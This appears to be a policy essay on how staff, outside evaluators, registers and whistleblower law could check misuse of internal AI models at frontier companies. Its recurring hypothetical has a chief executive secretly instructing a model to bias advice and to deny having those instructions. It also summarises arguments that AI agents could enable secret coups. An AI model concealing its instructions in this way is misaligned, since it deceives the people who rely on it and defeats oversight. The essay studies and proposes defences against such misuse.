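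The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | If staff who are not on an approved list make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
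| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The rule about colleagues comes from Anthropic's statement, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

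Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR reports that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI fired in October, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, although the access it gives METR is also voluntary.

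### Why outsiders may still need staff

In the hypothetical case of the hidden instruction, Anthropic's arrangement might help, because either engineer could tell a METR evaluator and Anthropic could not veto METR's report. At OpenAI, an engineer who was not on the approved list could not talk properly with Apollo until Apollo had involved the company. Apollo's assignment might not cover the problem anyway, because Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers' intentions, and this model would be doing what the chief executive intended.

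Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, its private evidence was existing company documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An evaluator with good access can check the documents and answers it is given, but may not know that a second set of instructions exists.

Bank supervision shows that access alone is not enough. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did not do enough to make it fix the ones they identified. Those supervisors had legal powers that METR and Apollo lack. AI companies also choose their own evaluators and could decline to renew an arrangement that became embarrassing.

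Staff rights could make outside oversight work better without giving employees the final decision. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, American employees can ask the government for an inspection, and their representative can accompany the inspector. An AI company's staff could have similar rights to request an investigation and to speak privately to evaluators. In October, METR proposed private staff interviews. A collective agreement or a law could guarantee these interviews, so that the company could not stop them if the evaluators found something serious.

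Critics could accept rights of this kind and still oppose a veto. How much power staff should have beyond these rights depends on the five conditions for an effective staff check. If only a handful of people know about a dangerous order, evaluators who can inspect the models' instructions will be more useful than a union. If staff know about the order but cannot lawfully tell a representative or an evaluator, they need a right to speak whichever check is used. Elected representatives would be a poor alternative to METR if they came to depend on management, and Anthropic at least requires its evaluators to hold no stock in the company. Staff who hold stock may be unwilling to act against their leaders. The objections about speed and competition matter only if staff can delay a decision, but without that power staff would have to rely on outsiders to stop a dangerous order.

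## Whether staff would know: a right to know about internal model uses and instructions

Only four people know about the hidden instruction in the hypothetical case, so a union, employee director or staff council could object to it only if one of the four talked. A right to know would entitle staff to learn how the company uses its own models internally and what instructions it gives the models. This right would matter most for misuses that leaders could otherwise hide from nearly all staff.

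Google struggled to hide a project that involved hundreds of people. In 2017 it began work on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and told only a few hundred of its 88,000 or so employees. Most of the others learned of it in August 2018, when the news site The Intercept revealed it. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work, and Google eventually abandoned the project.

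A much smaller group could keep a secret for longer. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, a secret shared by 300 people would have about a 95% chance of getting out that year, compared with about 4% for a secret shared by four. The 1% is invented, but the group of four would be much less likely to leak the secret at any realistic figure.

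### Why a misuse could stay hidden

AI agents may reduce the number of people who have to know about a leader's secret plans. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace these helpers. A leader planning a secret political campaign might once have needed analysts, writers and programmers, any of whom could have refused or told a colleague. If agents did most of that work, few employees would have reason to hear about it.

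Companies also restrict access to their most advanced models, partly to stop spies from stealing them. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that these restrictions will tighten until only the leadership, security staff and a few teams know what the latest systems can do. He guesses that companies typically announce a capability three to nine months after they first have it, and he expects leaders to lengthen that delay once AI automates their research. Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to work out whether the systems were trustworthy.

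Those numbers are guesses, but tests done shortly before release would miss any misuse before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such tests to crash tests for cars. Crash tests suit products that mainly endanger the customer, but a company's leaders can misuse a model that hasn't been released.

A few sentences of instructions can change a model's behaviour for everyone who uses it. In February 2025, users of xAI's Grok got it to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process to change the instructions, and it started publishing them. Members of the public caught both changes because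 many people used Grok and could compare its answers. Only employees use an internal model, and in the hypothetical case the chief executive has told it to deny having the instructions.

Even when several people notice a problem, their colleagues may hear about it late. OpenAI's responders noticed suspicious activity in a test as early as June 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

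### What researchers and staff have proposed

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI companies share information about what their models can do, the specifications for how the models should behave, and how the companies use their computing power. It also calls for audits of models, training data and code for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person. Figures on computing power could help expose a large secret project. But the recommendation to share information is a general principle, with no deadline and no fixed list of recipients or exceptions, so a company could claim to follow it by briefing two directors once a year.

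Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that a company write down which people and AI systems may use an internal model, and for what, and set up internal bodies to oversee those uses. The company would also share selected information with outsiders such as government agencies. The engineers in the hypothetical case could then compare the order with a written policy. Their colleagues could do so only if they heard of the order, and the oversight bodies would include an elected member of staff only if the company chose to include one.

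Kokotajlo doubts that telling the government is enough. If a company has already confided in the president, he argues, the president may see the next whistleblower as a traitor. He would have companies tell the public instead. Once a company's models reached set scores on certain tests, it would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all models still in internal use. It would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise the safety case online without prior approval. It would not release the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

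Kokotajlo concedes that hostile groups would learn some things sooner. He thinks companies exaggerate this drawback, since the Chinese government would probably find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He is more confident in the general case against secrecy than in any particular set of measures.

These measures would probably miss the order in the hypothetical case, because the outside researchers would test the model without the chief executive's added instructions and find nothing wrong.

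Staff have mostly asked for things other than this right to know. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Such tools would presumably need data from inside the companies, but the signers did not ask for staff to see any of it.

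Scott Alexander comes closer to such a right on Astral Codex Ten, where he suggests that organised employees demand data on how companies divide their computing power and on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Monthly figures could show staff, for example, that the company had moved a fifth of its chips from safety research to automated research, but they would not reveal a hidden instruction, because it uses hardly any computing power.

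### What companies must already disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models behind its products. Anthropic says its constitution covers its mainline, general-access Claude models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Neither document gives staff a right to read the instructions of every internal model. A company could follow its published document in all its products and still give an internal assistant secret instructions.

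Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, must give the EU's AI Office a description of how each covered model should behave. The description must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. But this requirement applies only to models that the company puts on the European market, and the description goes to officials, not staff.

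California's SB 53, which also requires a reporting channel for staff, covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company may redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

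The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and reports to the office. California's public records law does not apply to them, and the act gives ordinary employees no right to read them. The office would also be unlikely to hear of the hypothetical instruction, because biased hiring advice falls far short of the act's definition of catastrophic risk. German works councils have broader rights to information, but companies can still withhold many trade secrets from them.

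### The right to know about chemicals

American factory workers once handled many chemicals without knowing what was in them. Unions campaigned for local right-to-know laws, and in 1983 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Hazard Communication Standard. It requires employers to label containers, train staff when a new hazard is introduced, and keep a safety data sheet for each hazardous chemical where staff can read it during their shift.

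The standard requires companies to disclose a chemical's dangers even when its identity is a trade secret. The manufacturer must describe the chemical's effects on the data sheet and say that it has withheld the identity. In a medical emergency, it must give the identity to the treating doctor or nurse immediately, and it can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards. Otherwise, a health professional, an employee or the employee's representative can request the identity in writing if they give a health reason and agree to keep it secret. A manufacturer that refuses must explain why in writing within 30 days, and the person who asked can take the refusal to OSHA.

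The original rule let only health professionals see trade secrets. The United Steelworkers union sued, and in 1985 a federal appeals court struck down that restriction. If a law gave only outside evaluators access to an AI company's secrets, staff might have to bring a similar case.

An AI company could similarly keep a model's design secret but tell staff what the model does at work and whose interests it favours. But a chief executive can rewrite a model's instructions in a minute and has a strong motive to describe them falsely, whereas a chemical's dangers do not change overnight and outsiders can test a sample. Chemical data sheets have often been inaccurate even though most manufacturers have no such motive. When Kolp and colleagues checked a sample of them in 1995, only 11% were accurate on all four of health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits.

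### A usage register

Suppose an AI company with 3,000 employees keeps a register of its internal model uses for a panel of five people whom the staff elect. The register covers every change to an internal model's standing instructions, and every project that uses more than a set amount of computing power. It does not record individual conversations. Two of the five panel members have security clearance and can read more than the others:

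| Field | All staff | Whole panel | Two cleared members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and number of users | Monthly totals | Yes | Yes |
| Who ordered and approved the use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | Broad category | One-sentence description | Full description |
| Computing power | Share of company total | Yes | Yes |
| Work by agents without human review | Monthly totals | Yes | Yes |
| Text of standing instructions | No | Summary | Full text |
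| Model design | No | No | Only if they need it to judge a complaint |

Engineers would have to record a change to standing instructions before it took effect, and any other use of the model within 24 hours. The company could hide an entry from the panel for 30 days, for instance while it investigated a suspected spy, but only if an outside evaluator read the entry first and agreed. The company could renew the delay once. Anyone authorised to run the model could remove a dangerous instruction immediately and record the removal afterwards.

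If the engineers in the hypothetical case followed these rules, the two cleared members would read the order before it took effect, so the chief executive would probably try to evade the register.

The register would slightly increase the risk of leaks. Telling the panel about a project would make little difference if 100 people already knew, but would more than double the number if only four did. Informing more people is the panel's purpose, but it is also why leaders would resist it. Members could read entries on a secure terminal, and the company would want a log of who had opened each one. That log could also expose whistleblowers. Alexander warns that companies hunting for a leaker check how often each employee opened the leaked document. It would be safer for the outside evaluator to hold the log and release only the part relevant to a specific leak.

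The panel could also have too much to read. If the company made 40 changes to standing instructions a day, and each took five minutes to check, the two cleared members would each need 100 minutes a day to split the work. With agents writing instructions for other agents, the number could easily reach 4,000 a day, or 333 hours of reading. If the members read 40 of those at random, they would have a 1% chance of finding a single bad entry and a 63% chance of finding at least one of a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Random checks would be much better at catching repeated abuse than at catching a single bad order. The members could improve their odds by always reading instructions for widely used models, and any that concerned hiring, elections or the company's own executives.

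False entries are the hardest problem. The chief executive could tell an engineer to record a harmless instruction and give the model a different one. To guard against this, the system that runs the model could automatically record a cryptographic fingerprint of the text it receives, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The panel would compare it with the code for the text in the register. The chief executive would then need someone to tamper with the recording system or run the model outside it.

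Totals would help expose larger projects. If the company operated 100,000 chips and the register accounted for 96,000, the panel could ask what the other 4,000 were doing. But neither the totals nor the fingerprints would reveal a bias that someone had trained into the model, because such a model would need no secret instructions. Finding that bias would require the kind of audit that *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends.

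### The October 2026 dismissals

Panel members would also need to know whom they could tell about an entry. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 after an investigation into suspected leaks to an outsider, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The three already knew about the danger that worried them. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be more powerful but harder to understand or control, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist.

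On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. OpenAI fired all three a week after it checked their phones.

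OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and denied firing anyone for raising concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

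*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, although she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

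Alexander gives no evidence for his view that the accusations are false, and the press reports don't settle the question. OpenAI has published no proof that the three leaked anything. The three deny it, but outsiders can't check that without the company's records.

Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that they fear the dismissals have made former colleagues less willing to speak freely. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that Balesni worried OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, though the company said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors. The chemical standard offers one model. The employee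 makes a written request and signs a confidentiality agreement, so both sides have a record of what the employee may do with the secret. Panel members could sign a similar agreement naming the directors and evaluators they could discuss the register with.

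## Whether employee representatives may raise the alarm

An employee director can read board papers that other staff never see, but must keep them secret, usually even from the staff who elected the director. If the papers reveal a dangerous order, the director may know about it while the union that could call a strike does not.

The duty of confidentiality is justified because directors who expected a leak would settle sensitive matters privately before the meeting, and the employee director would learn nothing. But a representative who can't tell anyone about a problem is a weak check on the company's leaders, so it matters whom the law lets them tell.

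### Secrecy in German companies

Section 93 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires executives to manage with proper care and keep the company's secrets. Section 116 extends both duties to the supervisory board, including employee directors. Its members must act in the interest of the company as a whole, which German lawyers usually take to include the interests of shareholders, employees and the public. An employee director can therefore oppose a dangerous order in the boardroom without being disloyal, but generally can't describe it to the workforce.

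A director whose disclosure harms the company may have to pay for the damage, and it is up to them to prove that they took proper care. Under section 404, revealing a company secret without authority is also punishable by up to a year in prison, or two years if the company is listed. Prosecutors can act only if the company asks them to. When the accused sits on the supervisory board, the executives make that request, so the chief executive in the hypothetical case would have a say in whether the director faced charges.

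A company can't solve this by rewriting its articles of association. In a 1975 case about the chemical company Bayer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a company's articles can neither loosen nor tighten the statutory duty of secrecy. The Stock Corporation Act makes an exception for local authorities that own shares. A director put on the board by a city may report to the city, and may include trade secrets if they are relevant to the report, but the officials who read it must keep those secrets confidential. Employee directors have no similar right to report to a works council.

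Works council members have a somewhat narrower duty under section 79 of the Works Constitution Act. It covers trade and business secrets that they learn through their position and that the employer has expressly told them to keep. They may still discuss these secrets with each other and with the employee directors, but an employee director generally can't warn the works council about a secret.

If an engineer told the works council about the hidden instruction, section 79 might not apply until the chief executive told the council to keep it secret. The council members' employment contracts and general trade secrets law could still prevent them from publishing it. Representatives can sometimes dispute an employer's decision to label information confidential. *How to deal with confidential information* (2021), a guide for European works councils, says they can challenge a duty of confidentiality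 in court.

### Grøngaard and Bang

The leading European case on what an employee director may tell a union is *Grongaard & Bang* (2005), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities. Knud Grøngaard was a staff-elected director of RealDanmark, a listed Danish financial company with almost 7,000 employees. In August 2000 he told Allan Bang, the head of the financial workers' union, that the company planned merger talks with Danske Bank. They spoke again in late September about the timetable and the expected jump in RealDanmark's share price.

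Bang passed the news to several colleagues at the union. One of them bought about €48,000 of RealDanmark shares and later about €214,000 more. When the companies announced the merger on 2 October, the share price rose by about 65%. He sold for a profit of about €180,000 and received a six-month prison sentence for insider dealing. Danish prosecutors also charged Grøngaard and Bang, who had not traded, with disclosing inside information.

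European law at the time let people disclose inside information only "in the normal course" of their job or duties. The Court of Justice ruled that an employee director could rely on this exception if two conditions held:

- The disclosure had a close link to the director's duties.
- It was strictly necessary for carrying them out.

National courts had to read the exception narrowly and consider how sensitive the information was. They also had to bear in mind that each additional disclosure made misuse more likely. Bang had to meet the same test each time he told a colleague.

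ETUC, the European confederation of trade unions, called the court's approach very restrictive. Two Danish courts fined Grøngaard 5,000 kroner, but the Danish Supreme Court later cleared him, according to *The duty of secrecy of employee representatives* (2010) by the Danish law firm Gorrissen Federspiel. The judges noted that the merger could eliminate up to 3,500 jobs and that he had wanted to discuss what position to take on it. The firm concludes that an employee director may consult the union if the matter is significant to employees and the consultation helps the director look after their interests. It adds that an employer probably can't override this with a blanket ban on discussing board meetings.

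An employee director at a Danish AI company could use this ruling to justify consulting the union's head about a plan to automate research, since the plan threatens jobs. Discussing a military contract that threatened no jobs would be harder to justify. The hidden instruction falls in between, because it biases advice on hiring but also on security and research. Even where the ruling applies, it permits the director to talk to one trusted official and would not cover a message to all staff. The share purchases at the union make that limit easier to defend.

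The ruling also left much to national law, so a German court would start from Germany's stricter rules on board secrecy and might well decide a similar case differently.

### A staff-nominated director in Delaware

A director of a Delaware company owes loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, no matter who nominated the director. If staff elected a director at Anthropic or OpenAI, that person could speak up for employees but couldn't put their interests ahead of the company's. Directors also have to keep board discussions confidential. Delaware has no specific crime of revealing board secrets, but a company can sue a director who reveals them for breach of duty.

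In return, a director can ask a court to enforce the right to inspect company records, and a company that wants to refuse has to show that the request is improper. In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), the directors of a hotel company had shut out a colleague connected to its largest stockholder while they worked on a deal. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that a board can withhold privileged legal advice from a director in three situations:

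- The director has agreed to this in advance.
- The board has openly formed a special committee with its own lawyers.
- The director and the company have become such clear adversaries that the director can't expect to share its lawyers.

A board that disliked its employee director could use the second or third of these. It might set up a committee on "model security" without the director, or treat the director's first complaint as the start of a legal dispute. Neither would justify withholding ordinary business records, such as the text of a model's instructions. But the director would have to know what to ask for, and a lawsuit over access would probably take weeks or longer.

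Delaware courts have been more relaxed about directors who represent investors. The Kalisman court said that when everyone understands a director to be a stockholder's representative, the stockholder can generally see what the director sees. The same court limited this in Icahn Partners v. deSouza (2024), holding that a director whom Carl Icahn's funds had nominated at the biotechnology company Illumina could not pass them privileged information, because the funds had no right to appoint him and had not elected him with their own votes.

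If the company's certificate gave staff the right to elect a director, they would have a better claim than Icahn did. They could argue that their elected council should see what the director sees, as a large investor's fund would. No Delaware court has decided such a case, and judges might hesitate to treat thousands of employees like one fund with a compliance department. It would be safer for the company to name the council members the director may consult and have them sign confidentiality agreements.

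### What a stock-market listing changes

Directors of a listed company must also follow rules on inside information. The European Union has since replaced the directive in Grøngaard's case, but its current Market Abuse Regulation has a similar exception for disclosures in the normal exercise of someone's duties. Inside information must be precise, unpublished and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. News that a chief executive had secretly biased the company's model could qualify, in which case the director would have to comply with both insider-dealing law and company law before telling a union.

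American insider-trading law gives more weight to motive. In the early 1970s a former officer of Equity Funding, a financial firm, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the firm was committing a massive fraud. Dirks investigated and discussed the allegations with clients, some of whom sold their shares. In Dirks v. SEC (1983), the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the law, because the insiders who informed him wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing for themselves. An employee director who warned a union for the same reason would probably not be guilty of insider trading, but could still breach the duty of confidentiality.

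When employees own shares, briefing them may also trigger Regulation FD, an American rule against selective disclosure to investors. If the board authorised a director to tell them something that could move the share price, the company might have to tell the public at the same time, unless the employees agreed to keep the information confidential.

Since Anthropic listed its shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has also protected employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If Anthropic had told investors that nobody could secretly change its internal models, an order like the one in the hypothetical case might make that statement misleading. Employees could then report possible fraud, even if the order broke no other law.

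### Reporting to a regulator or the public

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects members of supervisory boards as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and the law generally protects them from liability for disclosing confidential information if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal a breach. They can go public if the authority has not acted properly within three months, or six in some cases. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public or someone may destroy the evidence.

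The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. Germany's implementing law also covers crimes, as well as offences punishable by a fine if the broken rule protects employees or their representatives. German employers can be fined if they don't tell the works council about plans to use AI in working procedures, so an employee director could argue that concealing the hidden instruction from the council was such an offence, and report it. A lawful but reckless release would be harder to bring under either law.

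This gap is larger in the United States. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. According to the paper, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee, because federal laws for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

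The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. Employers who retaliated would have to reinstate the whistleblower and pay double the lost wages, and contracts could not waive these rights.

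The bill would give representatives less protection. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and anyone else "working for the employer" who can address the problem. An outside director might not fit the last group, and the bill does not mention unions or staff councils. It would protect an employee director's ordinary job but not the board seat. It would also cover only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that a director who broke a duty of secrecy was not protected.

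The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues report. Grassley also tried to speed his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version has been in committee since May 2025 without a vote on its text.

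If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Grassley is a Republican, but the bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily end its chances.

### DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause

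Ordinary staff don't owe a director's duties, but their contracts can also stop them from speaking out. When the union organiser Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind, she published its employment agreement for researchers. Steinhorn reports that the agreement bars employees for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Liguori found no clause as restrictive at the other frontier laboratories she looked into. After her campaign, DeepMind was considering removing or softening the clause in existing contracts.

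A clause of this kind goes further than a confidentiality agreement, which covers only secrets. A former researcher could breach it by criticising a contract that newspapers had already reported. It would be particularly awkward for elected representatives, since candidates for a staff seat have to be able to tell voters what is wrong with the current leaders. Former employees would also make good outside representatives, because they know the company and no longer depend on it for a salary, but a lifelong clause would still bar them from criticising it.

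British law makes such a clause void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for instance about a crime or a danger to health and safety. It also protects union members from punishment for taking part in union activities. But a former employee's view that a lawful military contract is immoral would often fall outside both protections, and views like this led many DeepMind staff to organise.

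OpenAI also used money to discourage departing employees from criticizing it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most employees would find it hard to risk that much money, and those who sign such agreements are unlikely to say so publicly.

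### An employee director learns of the order on a Monday

Suppose one of the two engineers in the hypothetical case tells an employee director about the hidden instruction on a Monday morning. The director still works at the company and wants to act lawfully. They could approach people in this order:

| Whom to tell | German company | Delaware company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Their own lawyer | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence |
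| 2. The full board | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A regulator | Yes, if whistleblower law covers the suspected breach | Yes, if they suspect illegal conduct, though protection against retaliation varies |
| 4. The public | Only if the regulator fails to act in time, or in an emergency | Rarely with any protection |
| Staff, works council or union | Generally no | Only with the board's permission or under company rules that allow it |

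In Germany, the director can speak freely to the rest of the supervisory board, because its other members have the same duty of secrecy. The director can demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks of the chair calling it. If the chair refuses, the director can call the meeting. Before the meeting, the director could ask the executives to report to the whole board, but that would warn the chief executive, who could delete the instruction within a minute, so it would be wiser to secure a copy first.

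The director can report to the Federal Office of Justice, which runs Germany's main external reporting office, without waiting for the meeting. The director couldn't tell the works council, but the engineer probably could, since German trade secrets law lets employees give their representatives information the representatives need for their work. On Monday, the director might do best to advise the engineer to go to the works council, which could then demand that the company withdraw the biased hiring instructions.

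In Delaware, the director would probably start with board members independent of the chief executive, and request the model's instructions in writing. Company bylaws determine who can call a special meeting, and often a single director can't. A 2016 federal law protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the instruction was legal, that protection would not apply, and the director would depend on the other directors to act.

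Neither director could lawfully email the staff that Monday. The German director might be able to go public straight away by showing that the chief executive was likely to destroy the evidence. But the director could be prosecuted if a court later decided that the order was not a breach covered by the whistleblower law.

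## Whether representatives stay independent: the Volkswagen record

Representatives who may lawfully speak about a dangerous order may still stay silent if they have come to depend on the people they are supposed to watch. Volkswagen, the German carmaker, is the best test of this because its staff have had more influence over management than staff at almost any other large company. Their representatives have saved many jobs. But one leader of the representatives was sentenced to prison over money he took from the company, and none of them is known to have noticed a huge emissions fraud there.

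### Why staff are so strong there

Staff hold ten of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, as at other German companies of its size. The chair, who comes from the shareholders' side, can usually break a tie against them, but Volkswagen's shareholders want different things. The Porsche and Piëch families held 31.5% of the equity and 50.7% of the votes in 2016, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016). The state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, held 12.4% of the equity and 20% of the votes.

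Lower Saxony also fills two of the ten shareholder seats. Its politicians want to keep jobs in the state, so they often side with the staff. Together, the state and staff representatives have 12 of the 20 votes, enough to outvote the other shareholders.

The state's special position dates from the Volkswagen Act of 1960, which privatised the company. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against several of the act's provisions, including the government's right to appoint board members, according to a paper by the state chancellery, the Niedersächsische Staatskanzlei. Lower Saxony kept its two seats through a clause in the company's articles. The ruling left in place a rule, described in *Das Volkswagen-Gesetz und die Rechtsprechung am EuGH*, that two-thirds of the supervisory board must approve building or relocating a plant. This requires 14 of the 20 votes, so the ten staff representatives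 can block a relocation even if every shareholder representative wants it. The rule does not mention simply closing a plant, so staff may need the state's two votes to stop a closure.

No frontier AI company has a shareholder like Lower Saxony, so employee directors at these companies would probably have less power than those at Volkswagen, even if they held half the board seats.

### Secret bonuses and paid trips

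Klaus Volkert, a trained smith, joined Volkswagen in 1969. He became a full-time works council member in 1978 and chaired the company's main works councils from 1990, while also sitting on the supervisory board. BGH (2009), from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes what happened next.

In 1991 Volkswagen created a four-person commission, which included Volkert, to set the pay of its full-time works council members. His own pay more than doubled, reaching the equivalent of almost €200,000 in 1993. That year the company was in such trouble that 30,000 layoffs in Lower Saxony looked inevitable. Peter Hartz, a new personnel director whom Volkert had recommended, avoided them by introducing a four-day week at lower pay, with the works council's consent.

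In 1994 Volkert asked for better pay for Volkswagen's executives and for himself. Hartz began paying him a special annual bonus that normally went only to board members of the group's brands. The 11 bonuses up to 2004 came to €1.95 million before tax, and Volkert's income peaked at nearly €700,000 in 2002. Hartz bypassed the pay commission and did not tell the rest of the management board about the bonuses. The office that handled executives' salaries paid the bonuses in strict confidence, and Volkert received no payslips for them.

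Hartz also told Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, the manager who organised the works councils' travel, to treat their leaders generously. Volkswagen ended up paying for prostitutes, holidays, jewellery, tailored suits and regular gifts of cash. Gebauer reclaimed the money with receipts he wrote himself, which vaguely described the spending as works council business. When two colleagues raised concerns in 1997, Hartz replaced one of them and told the successor not to check the claims. The company also paid almost €400,000 on sham invoices for work that Volkert's girlfriend never did.

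The trial court put the losses Gebauer caused at about €1.2 million. The losses mostly stopped in 2004, after the chief executive heard that Gebauer had behaved badly while drunk in a Berlin hotel and asked Hartz to look into it. Hartz banned the homemade receipts and again required a second signature on claims, and travel spending fell by 85%.

The affair became public in 2005, and Hartz resigned. In January 2007 the regional court in Braunschweig gave him a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of 360 days' income, as LG Braunschweig's *Untreue durch Zahlung einer gesetzlich nicht vorgesehenen Vergütung an Betriebsratsmitglieder* (2008) reports. He had confessed to breach of trust, a crime against the company's assets, and to illegally favouring a works council member. In 2008 the same court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison and gave Gebauer a one-year suspended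 sentence.

The BGH upheld Volkert's and Gebauer's sentences in 2009 but removed their convictions for illegal favouring. Prosecutors can pursue that offence only if the employer, the works council or a union files a complaint, and the managers who signed Volkswagen's complaint had no authority to do so. Volkert therefore went to prison for his part in misusing the company's money, not for anything he had done to the employees who elected him. Individual employees cannot file a complaint, and a commentary published with the Hartz judgment pointed out that those who can are typically part of the arrangement themselves.

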